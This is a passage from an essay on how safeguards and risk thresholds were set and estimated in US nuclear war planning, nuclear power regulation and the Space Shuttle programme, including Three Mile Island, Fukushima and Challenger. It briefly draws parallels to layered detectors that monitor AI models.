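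In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). They also estimated that even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet strategic attack forces, although the plan required 95% assurance against targets that directly threatened the United States. Part of the gap probably came from targets missing from the list. In late 1960 American planners still didn't know where the Soviet Union was putting its intercontinental missiles, so assigning more weapons to known bases would not have helped destroy them.

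### Objections and a defence

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited the planning staff in November 1960. He thought the plan should go into effect as the best available, but warned that its damage criteria might lead to overkill and inflate the number of weapons the military said it needed. The staff had stressed how objective its computer calculations were, but Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many steps involved judgement that the calculations seemed of very secondary importance. He feared that when the staff planned for the smaller force left after a surprise attack, inefficient weapon assignments would produce "evidence" that the country had too few weapons.

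The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained about the level of damage and civilian deaths. They wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, and then to send fewer weapons. Admiral Harry Felt, who led the Pacific Command, also worried about fallout on his own forces and on friendly nations.

General Thomas Power ran both the planning staff and the Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. He replied that Kistiakowsky's conclusions showed he was not fully familiar with the staff's procedures, and he considered the existing guidance good enough for the next plan. When the commands argued about how much darkness and bad weather would reduce the chance of a successful delivery, Power said it was better to err on the side of pessimism. A Pentagon study partly supported him, concluding that the alert force, the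 part ready for immediate launch, exceeded the required damage level only slightly. However, the study compared the effects of single weapons, while the plan often assigned several to one target.

Power's pessimism makes sense for a single target, since a surviving Soviet base could destroy American cities. It's harder to defend for a thousand targets at once, when nobody has added up the harm the extra weapons would do to people nearby.

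Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, sketched a much smaller attack for the White House. It needed 41 bombers to reach their first targets, the bomber bases and missile sites that most threatened the United States. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would be lost or turn back, so he sent 55. Each bomber therefore had a 75% chance of arriving, and a 90% chance of covering each assignment would have required two bombers per assignment, or 82 in total. Kaysen could accept lower odds because later attacks would go after whatever the first had missed. He estimated that the initial raid would kill fewer than a million people, though most of the reduction in deaths came from the shorter target list. He called the one-quarter figure arbitrary and conceded that the raid might fail.

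### The 90% and 95% requirements

SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962 and gave the president more options, including attacks that spared cities as far as possible. The Joint Chiefs prescribed a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear targets. Planners could accept less if they had too few weapons, and could aim higher against certain targets if they had enough, so the requirement did little to limit the size of the force.

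The planning staff also had to agree on *p*, and the Strategic Air Command history records the arguments. For SIOP-62, planners had assumed that every 100 nautical miles, unknown defences would destroy 1% of aircraft and unknown hazards of low flying another 1%, and that 5% of bombs would fail. For SIOP-63, Power halved the loss to unknown defences, dropped the allowance for low flying and kept the 5% bomb failure rate. On a low flight of 1,000 nautical miles through unknown defences, these three factors alone would give *p* of about 0.77 under the old assumptions and 0.90 under the new ones. If nothing else could go wrong, the new assumptions alone would cut the number of bombs needed to reach 90% on such a target from two to one.

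The Strategic Air Command usually argued for the more pessimistic figure. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, thought this was because overkill had created a need for more forces and a larger budget, according to a recollection quoted in Burr's *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (2007). This motive can't explain every position the command took, since its representative opposed including the chance that an enemy attack would destroy weapons before launch, a factor that lowers *p*.

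SIOP-63 also required planners to add up the fallout contributions of successive weapons, where they had previously counted only the largest at each aim point. The totals exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some places. Planners reduced the size of weapons and raised the height at which they would explode, but under some conditions the fallout was still too high. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway, asked for further attempts to meet the limits, and had their staff re-examine the limits. The calculation still excluded fallout from Soviet weapons.

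SIOP-64 set a goal of 90% for everything except hardened nuclear targets. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) describes 95% as the requirement for top-priority targets, but the guidance it quotes is that damage expectancy at any one aim point should not exceed 95% "except for those targets of highest priority". On that wording, 95% was a ceiling for most targets, and the most important ones could go higher.

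Raising the required probability of success from 90% to 95% takes about 30% more weapons. *Review of the SIOP Guidance* (Taylor, 1964), a staff review that General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, circulated in June 1964, questioned whether 95% was an economical use of weapons. It also warned that the guidance was based on higher missile reliability than the figures planners later used, and that a more specific requirement might have been impossible to meet.

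Planners could have compared how many weapons different damage expectancies would take before setting a requirement. For fiscal year 1966, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sought the number of weapons needed for a 90%, 80%, 70% and 50% expectancy of severe damage to hardened targets. By the formula, an 80% expectancy takes about 70% as many weapons as a 90% expectancy, and a 50% expectancy takes about 30% as many.

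### What a wrong estimate does

The arguments about *p* mattered because planners were working towards a required probability. When the number of weapons is fixed instead, a wrong *p* harms the plan much less. The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* shows this with a simple model of 1,000 targets, ranked from most to least valuable. The top *x* targets hold a share (*x*/1,000)^0.3 of the total value, so the first 100 hold about half of it. A planner assigns each weapon to the target where it adds the most expected damage, using an assumed *p* that may differ from the real one.

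Take 187 weapons, a number the appendix uses, and the two values of *p* from the table above. A planner who assumes 0.6 spreads the weapons over about 136 targets, while one who assumes 0.4 doubles up more often and attacks about 97. Yet the two plans destroy almost the same value:

| Assumed *p* | Real *p* | Damage the planner expects | Damage the plan achieves | Damage the best plan achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
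| 0.4 | 0.6 | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 45% | 37% | 38% |

The wrong estimate reduces the damage by about one percentage point, but the forecast is off by six to eight points. The National Academies appendix concludes that accurate assumptions matter for predicting how well a strike will succeed but don't help planners devise a much more effective one.

Its figures show that this holds only for moderate errors. If planners assume that each weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target and the real chance is 0.2, they expect to destroy 56% of the total target value but destroy 17%, while the best plan for 0.2 would destroy 30%. A moderate error is fairly harmless when the number of weapons is fixed, but it matters more when each target must be destroyed with 90% probability. Mistaking 0.4 for 0.6 then leads planners to assign three weapons per target instead of five, or the reverse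 if they mistake 0.6 for 0.4.

### From weapons to safeguards

The arithmetic applies to safeguards. If three detectors each catch 60% of dangerous cases and miss cases independently, together they will catch about 94%. War planners had to worry about common causes of failure too, since one attack could destroy every weapon at a base, so they assigned weapons from different kinds of bases in different places to the same target.

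Excess warheads and excess safeguards do much less similar harm. A second warhead on a destroyed target can kill more people and spread more fallout, while a spare relief valve mostly costs money that could have reduced another hazard. Safeguards that interrupt normal work fall in between. Suppose each detector also stops 1% of harmless cases, again independently, and any one detector can stop a case. Three detectors then stop about 3% of harmless cases and five stop about 5%. A cautious estimate of *p* would therefore add false alarms by calling for more detectors, whether they monitor a pressure vessel or an AI model's answers.

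The United States never carried out any of these plans, so the records show how the requirements affected the demand for weapons but not whether a calculated 90% would have been 90% in a war. The incentives also differed from those in most safety work. Pessimism about *p* justified a larger force for the command that ran the planning, whereas a company that pays for its own safeguards saves money by being optimistic. If the company claims that each of three independent safeguards works 60% of the time when the true figure is 40%, it will report a 94% chance of stopping an accident when the real chance is 78%.

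## Nuclear power plants, from listed accidents to calculated risk

In the 1960s and 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission and, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gave American reactor designers a list of accidents that a plant had to survive, without saying how often each was likely to happen. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls such rules deterministic, meaning that they assess safety without considering the probability of an event.

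Most accidents on the list threaten the reactor's cooling. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at about 7% of full power at first and about 1% a few hours later. In a large plant, even 1% is some 30 megawatts. If water stops reaching the fuel, that is enough heat to melt it, which engineers call core damage.

### The accident list and the single-failure rule

The best-known accident on the list is a complete break of the largest cooling pipe, with water pouring from both ends. Designers had to show that emergency pumps would still keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The NRC calls the listed accidents design basis events. In a rule it proposed in July 2026, the NRC explains that these events identify the equipment that must meet stricter quality standards and show what it has to withstand. They therefore also determine how a plant spends its safety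 money.

For each listed accident, the designer also had to assume that something else went wrong. The single-failure rule, part of the general design criteria of 1971, requires a safety system to do its job even if any one component fails. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs two. Several failures with the same cause count as one failure, so the two pumps can't share a power supply.

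This is a per-hazard allocation, so two pumps satisfy it whether each fails 1 time in 50 or 1 time in 5. If the failures are independent, both pumps are 100 times as likely to fail together in the second case.

Regulators also required several barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and a containment building around them. These barriers are not independent, because overheated fuel bursts its tubes and can then melt through the vessel and raise the pressure in the containment building.

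### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often all of the same equipment fails. An event tree follows one initiating event through each safeguard in turn, with one branch for success and one for failure.

Suppose a small leak in the cooling system occurs once in 1,000 years. Control rods then have to shut the reactor down, and pumps have to inject water from a tank. Before the tank runs dry, operators have to switch the pumps to the water that has collected on the containment floor. Suppose also that the shutdown fails 1 time in 100,000, the injection 1 time in 1,000 and the switchover 1 time in 100. Where computers order the shutdown, as at Sizewell B in Britain, the shutdown figure has to include software failures too.

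| What fails after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Switchover by the operators | 10⁻³ × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Injection of water | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Shutdown | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Any of these (core damage) | sum | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

So this leak damages the core about once in 91,000 years, and the operators' step accounts for nine-tenths of that risk. If the containment then fails 1 time in 10, a large release follows about once in 910,000 years.

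The figure for each branch comes from a fault tree, a second diagram that works backwards from a failure to its causes. Here the two injection pumps each fail 1 time in 50, so the probability that both fail independently is 0.0004. Shared causes, such as a lost power supply, add 0.0006. A third identical pump would almost eliminate the independent failures but would not affect the shared causes, so it would make core damage only about 4% less likely. Training or automation that halved the operators' errors would make it 45% less likely.

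Suppose the large pipe break happens once in 100,000 years and leaves the operators so little time that they miss the switchover 1 time in 20. It then contributes about one-twentieth as much core damage as the small leak, although it is the more violent accident and designers spent the most effort on it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The numbers in that example are invented, but the first large calculation for real plants gave a similar result. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called WASH-1400, examined the Surry plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

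Large pipe breaks contributed little to this. At Surry the main contributors included small leaks, and at Peach Bottom they were transients (disturbances such as a loss of the normal water supply) followed by further failures. Human error, in maintenance and in the control room, contributed to many of the important accident sequences.

The study's executive summary drew more attention than these findings did. According to the summary, 100 reactors would cause an accident that killed 1,000 people about once in a million years, about as often as falling meteorites would kill that many in one event. The summary also gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. For core melt, that would put the true probability between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

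The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The group reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary.

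Yet the Lewis group wanted regulators to use the method more. An analyst can rank the ways a plant might fail without knowing the total risk accurately, much as the war planners' wrong estimates harmed their forecasts more than their plans. The group noted that small leaks, transients and human error contributed a great deal to the risk, and that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this.

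### Three Mile Island

Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

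The emergency pumps started automatically, but steam forming elsewhere in the system had pushed water up into the tank where the operators read the level. The system seemed too full, so they cut the flow from the pumps. Staff had also left valves closed on the backup feedwater line, and no one noticed for eight minutes. The operators shut off the leak after more than two hours. By then much of the core was uncovered, and about half of it melted.

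The listed safety equipment worked fairly well. The stuck valve was a single failure, and the pumps would have kept the core covered if operators had let them run. But the single-failure rule concerned components, and this accident depended on a misleading light and on training that taught operators to fear overfilling the system. Regulators had concentrated on the large pipe break, assuming that a plant able to survive it could survive smaller leaks. However, a small leak can continue for hours, so operators have more opportunity to misunderstand it than they do in the first minutes of a large break, when there is little for them to do.

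The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes.

WASH-1400 correctly identified the class of accident four years before Three Mile Island, but it did not predict that accident. Neither of the two plants it studied had a reactor from Three Mile Island's manufacturer. Early risk assessments also dealt mainly with steps that operators might leave out. The event tree above has the same gap, since it has a branch for pumps that fail but none for operators turning down working pumps.

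The containment building held, and the NRC estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray. The building had worked against an accident sequence that its designers had not foreseen, which remains the best argument for keeping some safeguards regardless of the calculated risk.

### Risk limits and safety goals

Once engineers could calculate a plant's risk, someone had to decide how much was acceptable. In 1981 Chauncey Starr proposed two limits. The upper one, described earlier, was 1 death a year for every 10,000 people. The lower one, a target for designers, was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everybody. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this lower limit both as 10⁻⁸ a year and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. A hundredth of the natural-hazard risk would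 be 10⁻⁸ if such hazards kill about one person in a million each year, and 10⁻⁷ if they kill about ten in a million.

The NRC adopted its own safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limits the yearly risk to about 5 in 10 million, or one two-hundredth of Starr's upper limit.

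Deaths a mile from a plant are very hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and how the containment breaks. The NRC therefore uses simpler figures alongside the goals: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release less than once in a million reactor-years. The 1986 statement set out a policy for judging regulations, and a plant didn't lose its licence for exceeding a goal. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, overstates the legal force of the two figures when it describes them as levels that operators are required to demonstrate.

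The goals also limit the risk to individuals close to the plant and depend little on how many people are exposed. A reactor beside a large city can meet them as easily as one in a desert. The goals don't cover land that people have to abandon. The NRC separately preferred sites with few people nearby, but its July 2026 proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

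### Calculated risk with the old margins

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, explains how to use a risk assessment alongside the older rules. It applies when the owner of a licensed plant wants to make a change, such as testing a pump every three months instead of every month. The change must comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on each other, and it must keep adequate safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the results.

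The NRC defines "small" numerically. It normally accepts an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year. An increase of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is acceptable only if the plant's total stays below about 10⁻⁴, and the NRC would not normally consider increases above 10⁻⁵. For large early releases, each limit is ten times lower.

Suppose the new pump schedule adds 2 × 10⁻⁶. A plant with a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make the change, but one with a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴ could not. A proposal to do without a containment building would fail the defence-in-depth requirement, even if a calculation showed that the core would almost never melt. The margins are meant to cover whatever the calculation has left out.

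Other changes made the rules stricter. Risk studies and operating experience drew attention to two events outside the original list: a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and a failure of the control rods to shut the reactor down. The NRC wrote a separate rule for each in the 1980s.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site and disabled 12 of the 13 generators, along with the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Three cores melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, blowing apart three reactor buildings.

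Some of the plant's backup generators were cooled by air and didn't need the seawater pumps. The flood didn't damage two of these, but it ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the plant. Only one generator, on higher ground at unit 6, still supplied power, and it kept units 5 and 6 from melting down.

Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and has two generators that each fail 1 time in 50. The plant then loses all power once in 50,000 years. If a flood also reaches both generators once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power about once in 980 years.

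The list of accidents the plant was designed to withstand included a tsunami, but the assumed height was too low. The original design allowed for waves of about 3 metres, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 TEPCO engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, and the company asked for more study before building anything. Risk assessment had not filled the gap, because the assessments of Japanese plants dealt mostly with failures that began inside the plant. Both listing accidents and calculating risk depend on someone taking the possibility of a large wave seriously.

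Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, so the accident would hardly count against a goal that limits prompt deaths, even though it forced well over 100,000 people from their homes.

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to acquire portable pumps and generators and to protect this equipment from floods and earthquakes. The order didn't specify which disaster would make the equipment necessary. It also allocates safeguards, but ties them to the loss of a function, cooling, so it depends less on a complete list of causes.

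### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, compared the calculations with actual accidents. They counted four core melts with major releases, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years of civilian operation. That is one per 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded to one per 5,000.

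The Fukushima melts had one cause, so it's fairer to count them as one accident when testing a probability. Adding Three Mile Island, which released little, gives three core-melt accidents at large plants. The world has accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. If the true rate were WASH-1400's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one accident by now, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. At the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, we would expect two, and the chance of three or more would be about a third. The record is therefore some evidence against the 1975 estimate but doesn't refute it, and it is compatible with the benchmark.

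Many engineers object to pooling these reactors. Chernobyl's Soviet design could become unstable at low power and had no full containment building, and no Western regulator would have licensed it. Fukushima's reactors dated from the 1970s. The AP1000, a newer American design that can cool itself for three days without pumps, has a calculated core damage frequency of about 1 in 2 million.

The objection is right about any particular plant, but accepting it leaves very little evidence. American commercial plants have had one core-melt accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. The AP1000 has only a few dozen reactor-years of operation. Showing by experience alone that the American fleet meets a target of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about three centuries. The pooled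 record is still useful for checking analysts' work, because an analyst of a new design could repeat past omissions, such as failing to account for the operators' misplaced confidence in 1979 or the wave in 2011.

### American rules in late 2026

The NRC is moving further towards calculated risk under a presidential order of May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale. The largest finished piece is Part 53, a new licensing route that took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). It is optional, and the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain available (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

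Risk assessment mostly supplements the prescribed analysis under the older routes, while under Part 53 it helps decide which equipment needs special treatment and how to plan for emergencies. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that applicants also propose their own risk measures and the levels they intend to meet. This suits reactors cooled by gas or molten salt, for which a list of accidents built around broken water pipes makes little sense. But it means the company helps choose the target as well as show that it meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr thought the technologist's role in a democracy ended with quantifying the risk.

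The accident list itself may change next. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal of July 2026 that bundles 17 measures, mainly for the older routes. One would sort accidents by how often the initiating event occurs. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, sets out three levels of treatment:

| Initiating event | Analysis |
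|---|---|
| Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods |
| Rarer, "beyond design basis" event | Realistic conditions, with all equipment working unless the event itself disables it |
| Rarer still | None, unless a regulation requires it |

In the middle row, the designer would no longer have to assume an unrelated failure, so the single-failure rule would in effect stop applying. The NRC argues from its experience with station blackouts and failed shutdowns that events in this row don't need the full set of requirements. The existing rules for blackouts and failed shutdowns would stay. The NRC would sort by initiating event because sorting by whole sequences, as in the event tree, would usually require a full risk assessment.

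The simpler method wouldn't distinguish a small leak that operators usually handle from an equally frequent one that they often mishandle, since both would fall in the same row. I worry most about the bottom row, because an event could drop out of the analysis entirely if somebody badly underestimated its frequency.

 Before 2008, a 15-metre wave at Fukushima might have been such an event.

Other parts of the proposal keep Regulatory Guide 1.174's mixture. According to the NRC slides, a company could replace a specific acceptance criterion with a risk-informed alternative if it showed that the alternative provided the same level of safety, which is a stricter test than the "no undue risk" standard for an exemption. The NRC expects to publish the final rule in December 2026, though its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission's review might slip into early 2027.

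NRC draft guidance would require equipment whose failure would do more harm to withstand rarer earthquakes, floods and other external hazards. This applies the principle that targets tighten with severity. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September on a second broad proposal, which includes a graded approach to earthquake design.

The proposed Part 57, for very small reactors, would limit both the radiation dose from an accident and the amount of fuel material in the reactor. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that an accident would result in a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary, roughly what three years of natural background radiation gives in the United States. The reactor could also hold no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material, regardless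 of the accident analysis. The NRC (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

The NRC's radiation rules require plants to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, with no fixed stopping point. POWER reports that in July the NRC also proposed replacing this requirement with explicit numerical limits and graded controls, because officials thought the wording had led to excessive caution at very low doses. Britain applies a similar principle to accident risk. According to Behrens and Özcan, operators there must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost disproportionately more than they achieve. Under this rule, a plant owner who has met every numerical target still has a reason to buy more safeguards if it can afford them.

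## The Space Shuttle and its list of critical items

While nuclear regulators were learning to calculate risk, NASA was designing the Space Shuttle with little use of failure probabilities. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. An orbiter carried the crew, a large external tank fed its three main engines, and two solid rocket boosters supplied most of the thrust at launch. Under a 1977 requirement, every subsystem had to be "fail-safe", meaning able to suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. This requirement resembled the single-failure rule for reactors, but it exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the heat shield.

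### How the list worked

NASA's engineers went through the Shuttle part by part. They asked how each part could fail, assumed the worst result, and put the part in a category:

| Criticality | Worst result of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle, but only if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, but only if the backup fails too |
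| 3 | Anything less |

A Criticality 1 part violated the fail-safe rule, so NASA had to redesign it or sign a waiver. Each such part went on the Critical Items List with a written argument for keeping it, called the retention rationale. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) concluded that NASA used these arguments to justify accepting existing designs, and found little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the failures. The rule therefore required a safeguard for each hazard but allowed waivers, and signing a waiver was much easier than adding a backup.

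### Why NASA gave up failure probabilities

NASA had tried calculating the risk during the Apollo Moon programme. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), the early results showed such a small chance of mission success that the agency turned away from the method. Apollo then succeeded, which made the calculations look wrong. Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, said, "Statistics don't count for anything" (IEEE Spectrum, *The Challenger Disaster*, 1989).

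A NASA safety analysis from February 1985 presented this as a difference in philosophy. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, quotes the analysis in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. According to the analysis, managers of crewed flights relied on "engineering judgment" because those flights had a very high success rate, while uncrewed programmes used numerical probability.

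Apollo's record was weak evidence for that. All 11 crewed flights brought their crews home, but this would happen about 31% of the time even if each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of killing its crew.

### The booster joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, the second as a backup to the first, and putty shielded them from the hot gas. The manufacturer, Thiokol, expected the joint to close more tightly when the motor fired, but in a 1977 test with pressurised water it opened by up to 1.3 mm. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, told their superiors in a 1979 memo that Thiokol's defence of the design was "completely unacceptable".

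The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how the joint's classification on the list changed. In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R, although according to the same entry nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall changed the classification to 1 in December 1982. The new entry described how the joint's movement could disable the second O-ring and listed the effect of a leak as loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Its retention rationale cited the good record of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a similar joint and only one O-ring.

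Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth Shuttle flight. Two officials told the commission that NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, which Weeks denied. Many managers still believed that the second O-ring would work except when the parts fit together badly. Marshall kept listing the joint as 1R in its problem reports until after the accident.

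Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the O-rings. It eroded one to a depth of 1.3 mm on the second flight, in November 1981, although the designers had expected no erosion. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could reach at most 2.3 mm and showed in the laboratory that a ring with a 2.4 mm cut would still seal. NASA relied on this margin of about 5% to accept erosion as a normal part of flying.

The leak test, one of the safeguards, probably made the O-ring damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the O-rings to check for leaks. They raised the pressure because the putty could hide a bad seal, but the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, and the holes then directed jets of hot gas at the O-rings. As the test pressure went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the joint between the booster and its nozzle rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Checking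 only that each safeguard was present would not have revealed the problem, because the putty, both rings and the leak test were all there.

In April 1985, the first of two O-rings in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 4.3 mm, against a predicted maximum of 1.8 mm, and hot gas reached the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a designation for problems serious enough to stop a flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and NASA headquarters did not know that it existed. Mulloy testified that he had also waived it for the next flight, Challenger's, but the commission found no record of that waiver. Five days before that launch, staff had recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error.

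Challenger launched in unusually cold weather. In 1985 tests, a squeezed O-ring at 100 °F (38 °C) stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but one at 50 °F (10 °C) had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because they left out the undamaged flights. In the full record, the joints between cases had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

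All four cold flights came after the increase in test pressure, which could also explain the difference, so temperature is best judged among the 15 flights at the higher pressure. The commission's records show damage on all four of the cold flights and 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged is about 1 in 90.

Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at an estimated 31 °F (−1 °C). A joint in the right booster leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

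### A list without an order

More than three years before the Challenger accident, NASA had identified the hazard that caused it, described how it would develop and predicted the result. But the categories ranked parts only by the consequence of failure, so a Criticality 1 part that might fail once in 50 flights had the same label and needed the same waiver as one that might fail once in a million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe the list as static, qualitative and limited to single, independent failures.

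Officials still ranked the items by impression. Weeks told the commission that people in the programme had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

NASA could have corrected that impression from its flight records, but nobody there was tracking the trend. The Presidential Commission found that the chief engineer, who was responsible for safety and reliability across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. A ranked list would have made the joint harder to overlook, but it would have helped little if headquarters still didn't receive the reports.

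### 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one.

Flight data supported the higher estimate. A range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Excluding the early flights of new designs, the failure rate was about 1 in 50. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean a failure about once in 50 flights.

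Management rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no people. It argued in a 1985 analysis that with a crew on board, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates of the main engines' failure probability differed almost as much. The manufacturer's engineers gave 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and NASA management again 1 in 100,000. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. Feynman assumed at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds and 500 seconds of running per mission, which gave a rough estimate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. On these figures, the boosters deserved attention before the engines, but engineers could not have made that comparison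 from the Critical Items List.

A reliability target would not necessarily have saved Challenger. If NASA had required a loss rate below 1 in 1,000 and let management supply the estimate, the Shuttle would have passed easily, because management's figure was 1 in 100,000. NASA could also have loosened its criteria under pressure, as it did for the engines' turbine blades. Its original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two test engines had survived. By 1986 the limit for one set of blades was the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks, and NASA defended it by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure.

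### Columbia and the later estimates

NASA redesigned the joint, and the Shuttle flew again from 1988. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry because debris had damaged its heat shield during launch. All seven crew members died. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists heat-shield problems on at least nine earlier flights, including a burn-through on a wing flap in 1985. As with the O-rings, the crews had come home safely each time. Even if NASA had applied the fail-safe rule strictly, it would not have helped, because it exempted the heat shield.

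By then NASA was calculating the Shuttle's risk, but Johnson reports that managers made better use of the results only near the end of the programme. The estimates themselves moved a good deal, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, by The New York Times (2005) and by SpaceNews:

| Estimate | Chance of a loss per flight |
|---|---|
| Before Challenger, as NASA's Shuttle director recalled it in 1996 | 1 in 10,000 |
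| Contractor's study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
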